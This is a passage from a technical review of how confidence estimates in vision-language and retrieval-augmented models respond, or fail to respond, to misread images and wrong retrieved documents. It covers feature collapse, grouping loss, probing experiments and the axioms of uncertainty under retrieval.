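This is a good objection to the strict form of the argument. It leaves open how much the vectors differ in a way that indicates trouble, and how well the language model can use the difference. The data processing inequality doesn't settle the second question, because it assumes an observer with unlimited ability to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a kind of information that depends on what the observer can compute, and shows that processing can increase it. This is why an image encoder helps, even though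 its output contains no more information about the scene than the pixels do: a language model can do more with the output. But the vectors may also contain traces of a smudge in a form that the language model has never learned to use.

The traces may also be missing. In *feature collapse*, an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. An encoder that had seen the Forbidden City thousands of times and Mukden Palace hardly ever might give a photograph of Mukden Palace nearly the same vectors as a clear photograph of the Forbidden City. The language model would then have no more reason for doubt than if the photograph showed the Forbidden City.

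van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explain how training can cause this. They studied networks whose last stage, a Gaussian process, becomes less confident as an input's features get farther from those of the training data. The training objective has a term for fitting the data and a penalty for complexity. Once the network fits the data, the first term stops changing, and the easiest way to keep lowering the penalty is to squeeze the features together. In their two-dimensional illustration, the network flattens the plane to a line, and a point that started far from all the training data lands on top of it. The last stage is then confident about that point, even though it is working exactly as designed.

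They also tested whether a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, could recognize that pictures of house numbers were unfamiliar. One existing method did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.498, although it classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. With constraints on the encoder, its AUROC rose to 0.959, and a second method's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained encoders also had different architectures, so the constraints may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the first method's result shows that an accurate encoder can discard every usable sign that an input is unfamiliar.

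The constraints limit how far the encoder $h$ can shrink or stretch distances:

$$L_1\, d(x_1, x_2) \leq \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \leq L_2\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

Here $d$ measures how different two inputs are in meaning. The lower bound, called sensitivity, rules out collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. The upper bound, called smoothness, keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would make the network generalize poorly, as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) notes. Ordinary training enforces neither bound. An encoder trained to recognize cats is helped by ignoring many differences between pictures, including some that may have revealed an unfamiliar animal.

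*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a mouse. In the earlier layers, the mouse's features are far from a cat's, but the difference has nearly vanished by the last layer before the output, and the network labels the mouse a cat. In an experiment with a network trained on handwritten digits, an earlier layer's features distinguished pictures of clothing from digits with an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.93 for the last layer's features. Some of the information about unfamiliarity was therefore lost by the last layer, and a downstream model that received only that layer's features could not recover it.

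Collapse isn't inevitable, though, since a different architecture in the same experiment scored 0.99 from its last layer with no changes. *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical account of partial collapse in the encoders of vision-language models. In this account, the encoder maps images of distinct but unfamiliar classes to overlapping regions, and in the extreme case to a single cluster, where the features carry no information about the class. Simple attributes such as redness should survive, because they appeared on many kinds of object in training. The paper acknowledges that its main assumption, that information falls as images get farther from the training data, holds only on average. If the account is right, a language model might still detect an odd combination of colours and shapes when the encoder can't identify the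 object, which would be another case of implausibility in context.

### Calibrated on average, wrong about subgroups

A calibration check cannot detect that the 95.1% confidence on smudged scans is wrong. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) explains that calibration averages over each set of inputs that a model cannot tell apart, so the model can be calibrated as long as its errors within each set cancel out.

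Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical example. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people, and 60% of them do have cancer. But the group could consist of some people who all have cancer and others of whom only 20% do. The *grouping loss* measures this kind of error. Let $S$ be the model's confidence, $Q$ the true probability given everything in the raw input, and $C$ the average of $Q$ over all cases with the same $S$. The expected loss then splits into three parts:

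$$\mathbb{E}[d(S, Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S, C)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C, Q)]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(Q, Y)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

With squared error as the measure $d$, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among cases that get the same confidence. For the digit reader, the language model's total squared error is 0.951 × 0.049 = 0.0466, and its calibration loss is zero. If only the scan's legibility matters, the true probability is 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.60 in the tenth, so the grouping loss is 0.9 × 0.039² + 0.1 × 0.351² = 0.0137, or 29% of the total. With the log loss instead, the grouping loss is the same 0.11 bits that the flag removed. In general, when the downstream model makes the best use of $Z$, its grouping loss under the log loss is $I(Y; X \mid Z)$, the information about $Y$ that the interface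 left out.

In practice nobody knows $Q$, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues take cases with similar confidence, use a decision tree to divide them into regions according to the network's internal features, and check on separate data whether accuracy differs between the regions. This gives a lower bound on grouping loss, because it misses differences within a region. They tested 15 image classifiers on 30,000 pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as paintings, toys and origami. Most had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. On ordinary photographs they found little or none. A text classifier also had grouping loss on five topics that were new to it, but there was no evidence of any on the five it had trained on. Calibration on familiar inputs is therefore a poor guide to calibration within subgroups of unfamiliar ones, where upstream components are also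 likely to make more mistakes.

Language models have the problem even without an upstream component. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured confidence by agreement between samples. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy, but the match was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss on birth-date questions was 0.0021, less than the calibration loss of 0.0134. Grouping loss is an average and the estimate is a lower bound, so a small value doesn't guarantee that confidence matches accuracy in every group.

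One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as Chen and colleagues do. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) argues for a similar guarantee, because a model calibrated overall could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. A system can adjust confidence by group only if it can tell which group a case belongs to. The question shows whether it concerns a citation or a capital, but the transcription "7" doesn't show whether the scan was smudged, so the system can't treat smudged scans as a group unless the reader passes on more information.

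The loss can be considerable when someone acts on the confidence. Suppose that acting on a correct digit gains one point, acting on a wrong one loses nine, and asking the patient again scores zero. Acting is better than asking only if confidence exceeds 90%. A clinic that sees 95.1% every time will always act, and it gains 0.951 − 9 × 0.049 = 0.51 points per form on average. With the flag, it would act only on legible scans and gain 0.9 × (0.99 − 9 × 0.01) = 0.81. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that recalibrating the confidence and applying the right threshold is the best that any rule based on confidence alone can do. The clinic's confidence is already calibrated and its threshold is already right, so it could gain the other 0.30 points only by knowing more about the scan.

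## Vision encoders: does confidence fall when the image is misread?

The vectors an image encoder passes to a language model may carry signs that the image is blurry or shows an unfamiliar building, whereas a transcribed digit carries no such signs. Several recent experiments test whether the language model's confidence responds to them.

### Sorting failures by where they occur

Vo and colleagues, whose examples of Mukden Palace and the pale tussock moth appeared earlier, ran the most detailed experiment. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They used questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from the PopVQA dataset, and questions about plants and animals from a dataset based on the iNaturalist collection. They dropped yes-or-no questions and any question that at least one model answered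 correctly when a white canvas replaced the picture. This left 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 from iNaturalist.

They then gave each model a series of tests on each question. To pass the recognition test on the palace photograph, a model has to answer yes when asked whether it shows Mukden Palace and no when asked about three other landmarks. A model that guessed would pass one time in sixteen. If the model fails, they label the case *unknown entity*.

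If the model passes and answers the original question correctly, the label is *success*. If it passes but answers wrongly, Vo and colleagues ask the question again with the name in it, such as "In what country is Mukden Palace?" If the model now answers correctly, it could produce the fact but not from the picture alone, and the label is *unrecallable fact*. If it answers wrongly again, the label is *unknown fact*.

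The datasets contain few poor-quality images, so Vo and colleagues made their own for a fifth label, *visual-evidence failure*. They applied blur, noise, compression and downscaling together, at four increasing strengths, to images that a model had recognized. For each image, they kept the first version for which the model no longer accepted the right name.

With these degraded images excluded, unknown entities made up 6% to 26% of the iNaturalist cases, depending on the model, and 9% to 23% of the PopVQA cases. Unknown facts were more common, at 51% to 64% on iNaturalist and about 37% on PopVQA. So on these questions, the model had recognized what was in the picture before giving most of its wrong answers.

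An unknown entity isn't necessarily an encoder error, either. The encoder may represent the palace well while the language model has never learned its name. The recognition test covers both components at once, so finding out which one failed takes other experiments.

### What confidence and activations reveal

Vo and colleagues tried to predict these labels in three ways. They computed standard confidence measures, including answer probability and semantic entropy, and reported the best one for each model and each distinction, which gives confidence a slight advantage. They trained a classifier on the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step of the answer. They also trained probes on the language model's activations before it had written any of its answer. Here are the average PR-AUC scores, multiplied by 100:

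| Distinction | Chance | Best confidence measure | Classifier on token probabilities | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized or unrecognized | 74.5 | 77.7 | 76.9 | 86.7 |
| Degraded image or unknown entity | 31.4 | 34.0 | 59.1 | 97.0 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 29.6 | 31.4 | 53.6 | 62.7 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 49.8 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 53.5 |

Confidence was only slightly better than chance at indicating when recognition had failed. Its score was about 13% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 48% for the probe.

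For degraded images, the corresponding figures are 4% and 96%. However, this row compares two groups of images that the model failed to recognize. The model's confidence could be low on both and still score at chance, so the row tests whether confidence identifies the cause of a failure, not whether it falls when the model fails. The probe's task was also fairly easy, because it only had to detect added noise and blur, which were present in every image in one group and none in the other. Its score of 97.0 establishes that the activations contain information about the condition of the image, but not that they contain information about the model's uncertainty over what the image shows.

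The probe used activations from the language model's layers, at the last position that holds part of the image, so information about the damage had already reached the language model. At the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins, a similar probe scored only 61.6. The classifier on token probabilities scored 59.1, and the best confidence measure scored 34.0. The information seems to fade before the answer begins, and the usual confidence measures then miss most of what is left. Someone with labelled examples could recover part of it from the output probabilities, but a user who sees only a percentage cannot.

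The table's chance score of 31.4 is odd. Vo and colleagues say they made the groups of degraded images and unknown entities equally large, in which case chance should be 50. A score of 31.4 would fit a split of about one to two. The ranking still holds because every method was tested on the same cases, but the absolute scores should be read with some caution.

A more serious limitation is that confidence predicted whether an answer would be right little better than chance even when the model had recognized the entity. The best confidence measure scored 31.4, against 29.6 for chance, so the weakness is not specific to misread images. The filtering may contribute to it, because Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of the models could answer without the picture. This left hard questions, and the best model got only 35% of the PopVQA questions right.

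Artificial damage also only partly reproduces the problems of real photographs, such as odd angles, poor framing and blocked views. Probes that Vo and colleagues trained only on PopVQA scored 84.9 on iNaturalist for degraded images and 74.7 for recognition. The recognition score is about the same as the chance score in the main test, so that probe may have learned little that applies to new kinds of images.

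The probes were still good enough to be useful. Vo and colleagues used them to predict how a model would fail, and had GPT-5 provide a matching repair:

- For a degraded image, it generated a cleaner version.
- For an unknown entity, it named and described what was in the picture.
- For an unrecallable fact, it rewrote the question to include the name that the original model had given.
- For an unknown fact, it supplied up to three short facts.

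The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points for every combination of model and dataset. Gemma 3, for example, went from 31.0% to 63.9% on PopVQA. But the baseline was the model without any help, and the supplied facts accounted for the largest share of the gain in most combinations. The improvement may therefore come more from GPT-5's knowledge than from choosing the right repair.

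### Taking the image away

Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) ran a simpler experiment in *HalluPrism*, removing the image to see whether confidence fell in Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and two versions of LLaVA, an older open-weight family. Each model answered 14,610 questions from four datasets, once with the picture and once with a blank image. They then divided the model's confidence in the blank-image answer by its confidence in the original answer, and capped the result at 1. The average ranged from 0.91 to 1 across the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, so removing the image reduced confidence by at most about a tenth on average.

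Some of that confidence was justified, though. About 60% of the questions ask whether some object is in the picture, and a confident "No" is correct when the picture is blank. But a blank picture gives no support for a confident "Yes" to "Is the traffic cone to the left of the car?" The models gave the same answer with and without the picture in 38% to 97% of cases, depending on the combination. The average ratio doesn't distinguish a model that repeats an unsupported answer from one that correctly changes its answer with the same confidence.

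The same confidence measure separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 for the four models. Confidence can do this while depending little on the picture at hand if it is lower on the kinds of questions that models tend to get wrong, such as those about small or unusual objects. It would then be a useful warning of errors on ordinary photographs but a poor one when the camera fails.

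Prakash and colleagues also tried to improve confidence scores by lowering them for answers that did badly on their tests, which included blurring, cropping, darkening and removing the image. All three of their formulas made confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers. For Qwen3-VL, even the best formula lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73. One reason is that nearly every answer kept its confidence when the image was removed, so penalizing this lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The test results were more useful for identifying the kind of error a model had made. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about charts and visual illusions, they raised the AUROC for this task from 0.634 to 0.769.

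### Blurring the part that matters

An image can also be intact except for the part that the question is about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used software to find the object that a question mentions, blurred only that region, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If $f(\cdot \mid x, q)$ is the distribution over the next token given image $x$ and question $q$, and $x_\sigma$ is the blurred image, the measure is

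$$\text{VSI}(x, q) = \text{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q) \,\|\, f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Zhang counts a prediction as insensitive if its KL divergence is below 0.05. Across six models and three datasets, between 40% and 97% of predictions were insensitive. The models tended to be insensitive on the same images, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was no more sensitive than one with 7 billion.

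Under this threshold, a nine-point drop in confidence can count as no response. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 95% on the clear image and 86% on the blurred one, and "No" the rest, the divergence is 0.043, which is below the threshold.

Zhang then took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive and trained a probe on the output of each model's image encoder. The probes could tell the blurred images from the clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely next token changed for only 2% to 11% of the images. Zhang concludes that the encoders detect the change and the language models fail to use it. Another possible explanation is that the blur often doesn't matter, since one can recognize a bus from its outline and the road around it. On the object questions in one dataset, Qwen3-VL was wrong 10.5% of the time on the fifth of the images where it was least sensitive,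 and never wrong on the fifth where it was most sensitive. Insensitivity was a bad sign there, but nearly 90% of the insensitive answers were still right. On another dataset, the most sensitive answers were wrong more often.

Blurring the whole image had a much larger effect. In a test with 200 images, only 6% of Qwen3-VL's predictions stayed insensitive, and the median divergence rose from 0.09 to 2.78. This can be consistent with the blank-image results because divergence measures how much the model's answer probabilities change, even if its confidence stays the same. If losing the image makes a model switch from 95% "Yes" to 95% "No", the divergence is 2.65, but the model is as confident as before.

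Ordinary confidence did not do consistently well in Zhang's experiments either. When the highest token probability was used to identify correct answers, its AUROC ranged from 0.484, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.853. It was the best available signal in 10 of 18 model-dataset combinations. In the other 8, the best signal included a measure of sensitivity to the image.

### Confidence in single words

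Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Commit*, report a more extreme figure, which is easy to misread. They studied diffusion language models, which predict all the words of an answer at once and fix them in place over several rounds, usually starting with the most confident predictions. At each step they ran the model twice, once normally and once with the connection from the answer to the image blocked, and compared the probability of each predicted token:

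$$g = \log p_{\text{image}} - \log p_{\text{blocked}}$$

A positive $g$ means the image made the token more likely. Of 15,360 predicted tokens, 76% had a probability above 0.9. Among these confident tokens, 96.6% had a $g$ between −0.1 and 0.1, so blocking the image changed their probability by at most about a tenth. For 87.5% of them, the image made no difference or lowered the probability.

The 96.6% figure counts tokens rather than answers, and it comes from only 60 samples. Many tokens in any sentence don't depend on a picture. Once a model has written "Forbidden", for example, it can predict "City" without the photograph. Both runs also included the words already in place, some of which may have come from the image. Of the tokens that depended strongly on the image, 57% were in the first fifth of the process. So the figure doesn't mean that 96.6% of confident answers ignore the image.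 It does show that answer probability is a weak signal in one respect, because a few words may depend on the image while the rest follow from those words and are nearly certain regardless of the image.

### How far confidence should fall

Confidence should fall when damage to an image makes the model less accurate, not whenever the image gets worse. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of damage reduce accuracy. They gave 14 models, including several of Google's Gemini 3 series, 273 questions with accompanying text, sound and either video or still images. They damaged one or more of these while leaving them intelligible to people. At the highest setting, visual noise lowered accuracy by more than 11 points on average. Lower resolution had almost no effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.2% right with the original material, 73.6% with noisy pictures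 and 85.1% with low-resolution ones.

A well-calibrated model should therefore lose confidence when pictures are noisy but not when they are merely coarse. A signal that measured only image quality would wrongly lower confidence on the coarse pictures. This is also a reason not to treat the probe for degraded images as a finished confidence signal, since a visibly damaged picture can still be good enough to answer the question.

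One result is weak evidence that models adjust to how reliable an input looks. When the pictures were very noisy, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text, though the difference was only one to three points for the four models studied most closely. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may use the picture differently when the text is obviously corrupt, but they stress that the result doesn't establish this. If this explanation is right, obvious damage would sometimes be safer than subtle damage, because the model can adjust how much it relies on the text.

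### Declining to answer

Models may also express doubt by refusing to answer, and the evidence on refusals is more favourable to them. In Fauzan and Surya's fog experiment, for example, one small model kept stating high confidence but usually declined to answer when it was allowed to call the image unclear.

In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied refusals more widely, using 28 models and 12,158 questions that cannot be answered from the image. Some questions contain a false premise, and others ask about something outside the frame, such as why a herd of elephants has gathered at the water. The researchers also corrupted the images and concluded that whether a model declines to answer depends heavily on visual information, not only on the language model. This is evidence against the idea that vision-language models express doubt regardless of the image.

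But the models declined to answer only 21.3% of the questions on average, with a range from 7.4% to 55.3%. Zhu and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer, so the average is probably lower than it would be on unselected questions. Several of the tested models are also old. Vo and colleagues cite a medical imaging study by Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which models could rarely identify artificially degraded images as poor, even when asked to, and went on to give inaccurate diagnoses. Models seem to express more doubt when a question includes an explicit option to decline than when it is open, but adding that option is not a dependable remedy.

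### Step-by-step reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. One may hope that this gives them a chance to notice that a picture is unclear, but it makes some confidence measures worse. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured confidence with the prediction rejection ratio. Suppose that a system discards its least confident answers first. The ratio is the resulting reduction in errors, relative to discarding at random, as a share of what a perfect ranking would achieve. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. For Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

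| Dataset | Answer probability, without → with reasoning | Agreement of ten samples, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro (exam questions as images) | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge about pictures) | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cats and dogs) | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

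Answer probability got worse on all four datasets, including the two where reasoning made the answers more accurate. On MathVista, accuracy rose from 64% to 70%. A version of the model trained specifically for reasoning reached 80%, but its answer probability was no better than random, at 0.011.

Welch and colleagues attribute this to the text the model has already written when it reaches the answer. In one of their examples, a model measures a 2-inch object as 3 inches long. Its reasoning gradually settles on 3, and by the time it writes the answer, "3" is almost certain to come next. The probability then measures how well the answer fits the reasoning. Any uncertainty about the image came earlier, when the model described it.

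They tested the explanation by hiding every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputing the answer's probability. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, this raised the ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, hiding random words did considerable harm, probably because a calculation needs its intermediate steps.

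The reasoning text thus acts as an interface inside a single model. Once it contains "3 inches", later steps use that number as given, however unsure the model was of the reading. One possible response is to ask the model for separate confidence in what it sees and in what it infers.

Agreement between samples avoids part of the problem because the model writes new reasoning for each sample. If it is uncertain between 2 and 3 inches, some samples will give 2. This method requires ten times as many answers, but on three of the four datasets it gave a better signal with reasoning than without. The exception was the pet photographs, where the task is almost purely visual. There, reasoning halved the ratio and didn't make the model more accurate.

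Of the four tasks, the one with those photographs also comes closest to testing whether confidence reflects a misread image. Sampling reruns only the language model, so all ten samples use the same encoder vectors. If those vectors make a photograph of Mukden Palace look like the Forbidden City, all ten chains of reasoning can start from that mistake and agree on Beijing.

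## Retrievers: does confidence fall when the wrong documents are found?

A damaged photograph leaves some trace in the image encoder's vectors, even if the language model makes little use of it. A retriever usually passes on only text, so the language model has to re-estimate any uncertainty about the retriever's choice from the passage's content. How well re-estimation can work depends on what went wrong in retrieval.

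### Four ways to retrieve the wrong thing

Suppose someone asks for the name of Manchester United's stadium, and the system passes on the ten highest-ranked pages.

| Failure | Example | Can the language model detect it from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage | A page about Charles Darwin | Yes, by comparing the passage with the question |
| Insufficient passage | A report of a United home win that never names the ground | Yes, by checking whether the passage contains an answer |
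| False or outdated passage | A page placing United at Wembley | Only if it conflicts with its own date, another passage or what the model learned in training |
| Missed better passage | A fan's page naming Wembley, while the club's own page ranks eleventh | No, because the text doesn't show what else is in the collection |

These failures overlap, since missing the right page often leaves the model with poor passages. But they require different checks. A model can detect an irrelevant or insufficient passage by reading it carefully. To detect a false one, it needs another source of information, because a passage that gives a clear, wrong answer looks complete.

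### Five axioms about uncertainty

Soudani and colleagues set out how uncertainty should change when a retriever adds a passage to a question. They compare the model's answer to the question alone with its answer after it has the passage, and state five axioms. For the stadium question, these are:

| Axiom | Answer without → with the passage | Passage | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford → Old Trafford | Names Old Trafford | Fall |
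| 2 | Wembley → Wembley | Names Old Trafford | Rise |
| 3 | Wembley → Old Trafford | Names Old Trafford | Fall |
| 4 | Old Trafford → Wembley | Names Old Trafford | Rise |
| 5 | Old Trafford → Old Trafford | Is about something else | Stay about the same |

Axioms 3 and 4 follow from the premise that wrong answers should be more uncertain than right ones. The other three rest on intuition.

They tested seven uncertainty measures on two small, now old language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The questions came from three datasets: Natural Questions (Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and PopQA (facts that are often obscure). They used ordinary retrievers such as BM25, which matches keywords, and Contriever, a neural network, in addition to the weak retriever, which picked documents at random, and the ideal one.

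The measures mostly satisfied axioms 1 and 3, which require uncertainty to fall, and mostly violated axioms 2 and 4, which require it to rise. With Llama 2 and Contriever on PopQA, semantic entropy moved in the right direction for 72% of the questions under axiom 1 and 94% under axiom 3, but for only 32% under axiom 2 and 29% under axiom 4. One would expect this pattern if the measures tended to fall whenever there was a passage, regardless of its content.

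Axiom 4 covers the most harmful case, in which retrieval turns a right answer into a wrong one. Here are the average changes for Llama 2 with BM25:

| Measure | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.933 → 0.636 | 0.945 → 1.325* |
| Semantic entropy | 4.152 → 3.552* | 4.160 → 4.312 |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.320 → 0.128* | 0.239 → 0.237 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. This version of semantic entropy weights every group of answers equally, so its values are higher than the earlier formula's. On PopQA, the model's wrong answers after retrieval were more uniform than its right answers before retrieval.

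A user sees only the confidence after retrieval, though, and it still gave some indication of whether an answer was right. On PopQA, disagreement averaged 0.128 for answers that retrieval had turned from right to wrong and 0.044 for those it had corrected. Confidence can therefore still help separate right answers from wrong ones while its overall level becomes misleading. If a developer chooses a threshold on questions without retrieval and then applies it to answers with retrieval, wrong answers may pass because even they look certain.

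### The assumption that the passage is true

The axioms assume that the passage is true and that the context doesn't contradict itself. Soudani and colleagues relied on this assumption in their main test, where they classified cases by comparing both answers with the known right answer, without checking the passage. If BM25 returned a page placing United at Wembley and the model followed it, the case would count under axiom 4 as an answer that contradicts its passage. Some of the falls in the table may therefore come from models that repeated a false page.

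A second version used a classifier to judge whether the passage supported or contradicted each answer. Semantic entropy again fell, from 4.941 to 3.822 on PopQA with BM25, when the model switched from a supported answer to a contradicted one. This makes the result more robust but still doesn't test what happens when the passage is false.

The assumption matters even more for the remedy they propose, which multiplies the uncertainty $U$ by a factor that depends on the passage:

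$$U_{\text{cal}} = (1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.90\,R_2)\,U$$

$E$ is the similarity of the two answers, $R_1$ is how well the passage supports the answer given without it, and $R_2$ is how well it supports the final answer. All three range from 0 to 1. When a fact-checking model supplied the support scores, the method raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on PopQA from 0.638 to 0.725 for Llama 2 with Contriever.

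Nearly all the weight is on $R_2$, the agreement between the final answer and the passage. If the passage falsely names Wembley and the model changes its answer from Old Trafford to Wembley, $E$ and $R_1$ are about 0 and $R_2$ is about 1, so the formula multiplies the uncertainty of the wrong answer by 0.30. If the model keeps Old Trafford instead, the formula multiplies the uncertainty of the right answer by 1.15. The correction helps when passages are mostly true, but it makes the uncertainty estimate worse when the retriever has found a false one.

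### Irrelevant passages

The evidence is mixed on whether confidence falls when the retrieved passage is irrelevant, though this should be the easiest failure to notice. When Soudani and colleagues gave Mistral a random document with each PopQA question, disagreement among its samples fell from 0.48 to 0.05, almost as low as the 0.03 it reached with the relevant document. Disagreement did not fall on questions where the answer stayed the same, so the drop must come from questions where the random document changed the answer. The model may have given the same refusal in all ten samples, which would also count as agreement.

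Models differ a lot in how added text affects their confidence. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models 2,206 multiple-choice medical questions, adding either an explanation of the right answer or three unrelated documents. The confidence of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters changed sensibly. When it answered correctly, its average probability for the chosen option rose from 0.42 to 0.54 with the explanation placed before the question, and was 0.41 with unrelated documents. Phi-3.5, a much smaller model from Microsoft, became more confident with either kind of text. Its average probability on wrong answers was 0.51 with no documents, 0.80 with unrelated ones and 0.84 with the explanation of the right answer placed before the question.

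Real retrievers more often return a mixture of good and bad documents. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, tested this by adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten that a retriever had found. They used multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by the number of options that a model couldn't rule out, a method called conformal prediction. One first takes questions with known answers and finds a cutoff $\hat{q}$ such that $1 - p$ is at most $\hat{q}$ for, say, 90% of the right options, where $p$ is the model's probability for the option. On a new question, the prediction set is

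$$S(x) = \{c : 1 - p_c(x) \leq \hat{q}\}$$

If the new questions resemble the old ones, the set contains the right option about 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty.

On DialFact, which consists of claims made in conversations, and LCA, which concerns a large code repository, the irrelevant documents made most systems much less accurate and, as one would want, less certain. On ODEX, a set of programming questions, they had little effect. Llama 3.1 had answered 88% of the ODEX questions correctly without retrieval, compared with 47% on DialFact and 21% on LCA, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that strong knowledge makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant text. This is plausible, but other explanations are hard to rule out with only three datasets. Retrieval hadn't helped on ODEX (accuracy with the basic retrieval method was 86%), so the model may have been ignoring the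 good documents as well as the bad ones.

Prediction sets can grow even on a question where the model's own probabilities haven't changed, because the cutoff is set using other questions with known answers. If irrelevant documents make the right options less probable on those questions, the cutoff loosens, and sets for new questions can grow as a result. Part of the measured uncertainty then depends on the answers people checked to set the cutoff. Set size also didn't always follow accuracy. On HealthVer, a set of health claims, retrieval corrected some of the answers that the model had got wrong by itself, but its sets for those questions stayed about the same size.

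### Insufficient passages and abstention

A relevant passage may still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Judging sufficiency doesn't require the right answer, so a system can do it while in use. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples.

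That is good evidence that insufficient context can be detected from the text, but the models answering the questions didn't reliably act on it. With insufficient context they often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, and retrieval reduced abstention overall, from 84.1% to 52% of questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this drop was an improvement, since retrieval also supplied many correct answers. Even with insufficient context, the models were right on 35% to 62% of questions, because they knew the missing fact, guessed well or pieced the answer together. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose those correct answers.

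Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from two signals, the model's own rating of its answer and a separate model's judgment of whether the passage was sufficient. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require several facts, this raised Gemma 2's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% when the system answered only the safest ones. The gain implies that Gemma 2's confidence did not fully reflect whether the passage was sufficient. For one other combination of model and dataset, the second signal added nothing.

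Newer results on abstention are more favourable. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measures how often models abstain when they should, and finds that one round of retrieval raised the average across 40 configurations from 17.1% to 56.4%. Letting the model request up to two more rounds lowered that average and added little accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained at first, then retrieved a passage about Magma Cubes and used it to answer a question about something else. More searching gives a retriever more chances to find text that only looks relevant, though the comparison doesn't establish that this caused the drop.

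Training is another possible cause of unsupported answers. According to *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), models trained only on answerable questions never learn what to do when the evidence is missing. Training on three versions of each question, with supporting, conflicting and missing evidence, led models to abstain when the retriever failed to find the evidence, with no significant loss of accuracy on supported questions. Partly relevant passages remain an open problem. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found the opposite problem, that some models often abstained even when the documents contained the answer.

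### Missed passages

The language model has no access to documents the retriever didn't return, but the retriever's scores might help show when it has returned the wrong ones. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to these scores. They set a cutoff so that 90% of the correct passages in a calibration set scored above it, and discarded every passage that scored below it. This doesn't mean that 90% of the passages above the cutoff are correct. A separate classifier used the language model's attention to the passages to predict whether the model's answer was consistent with them.

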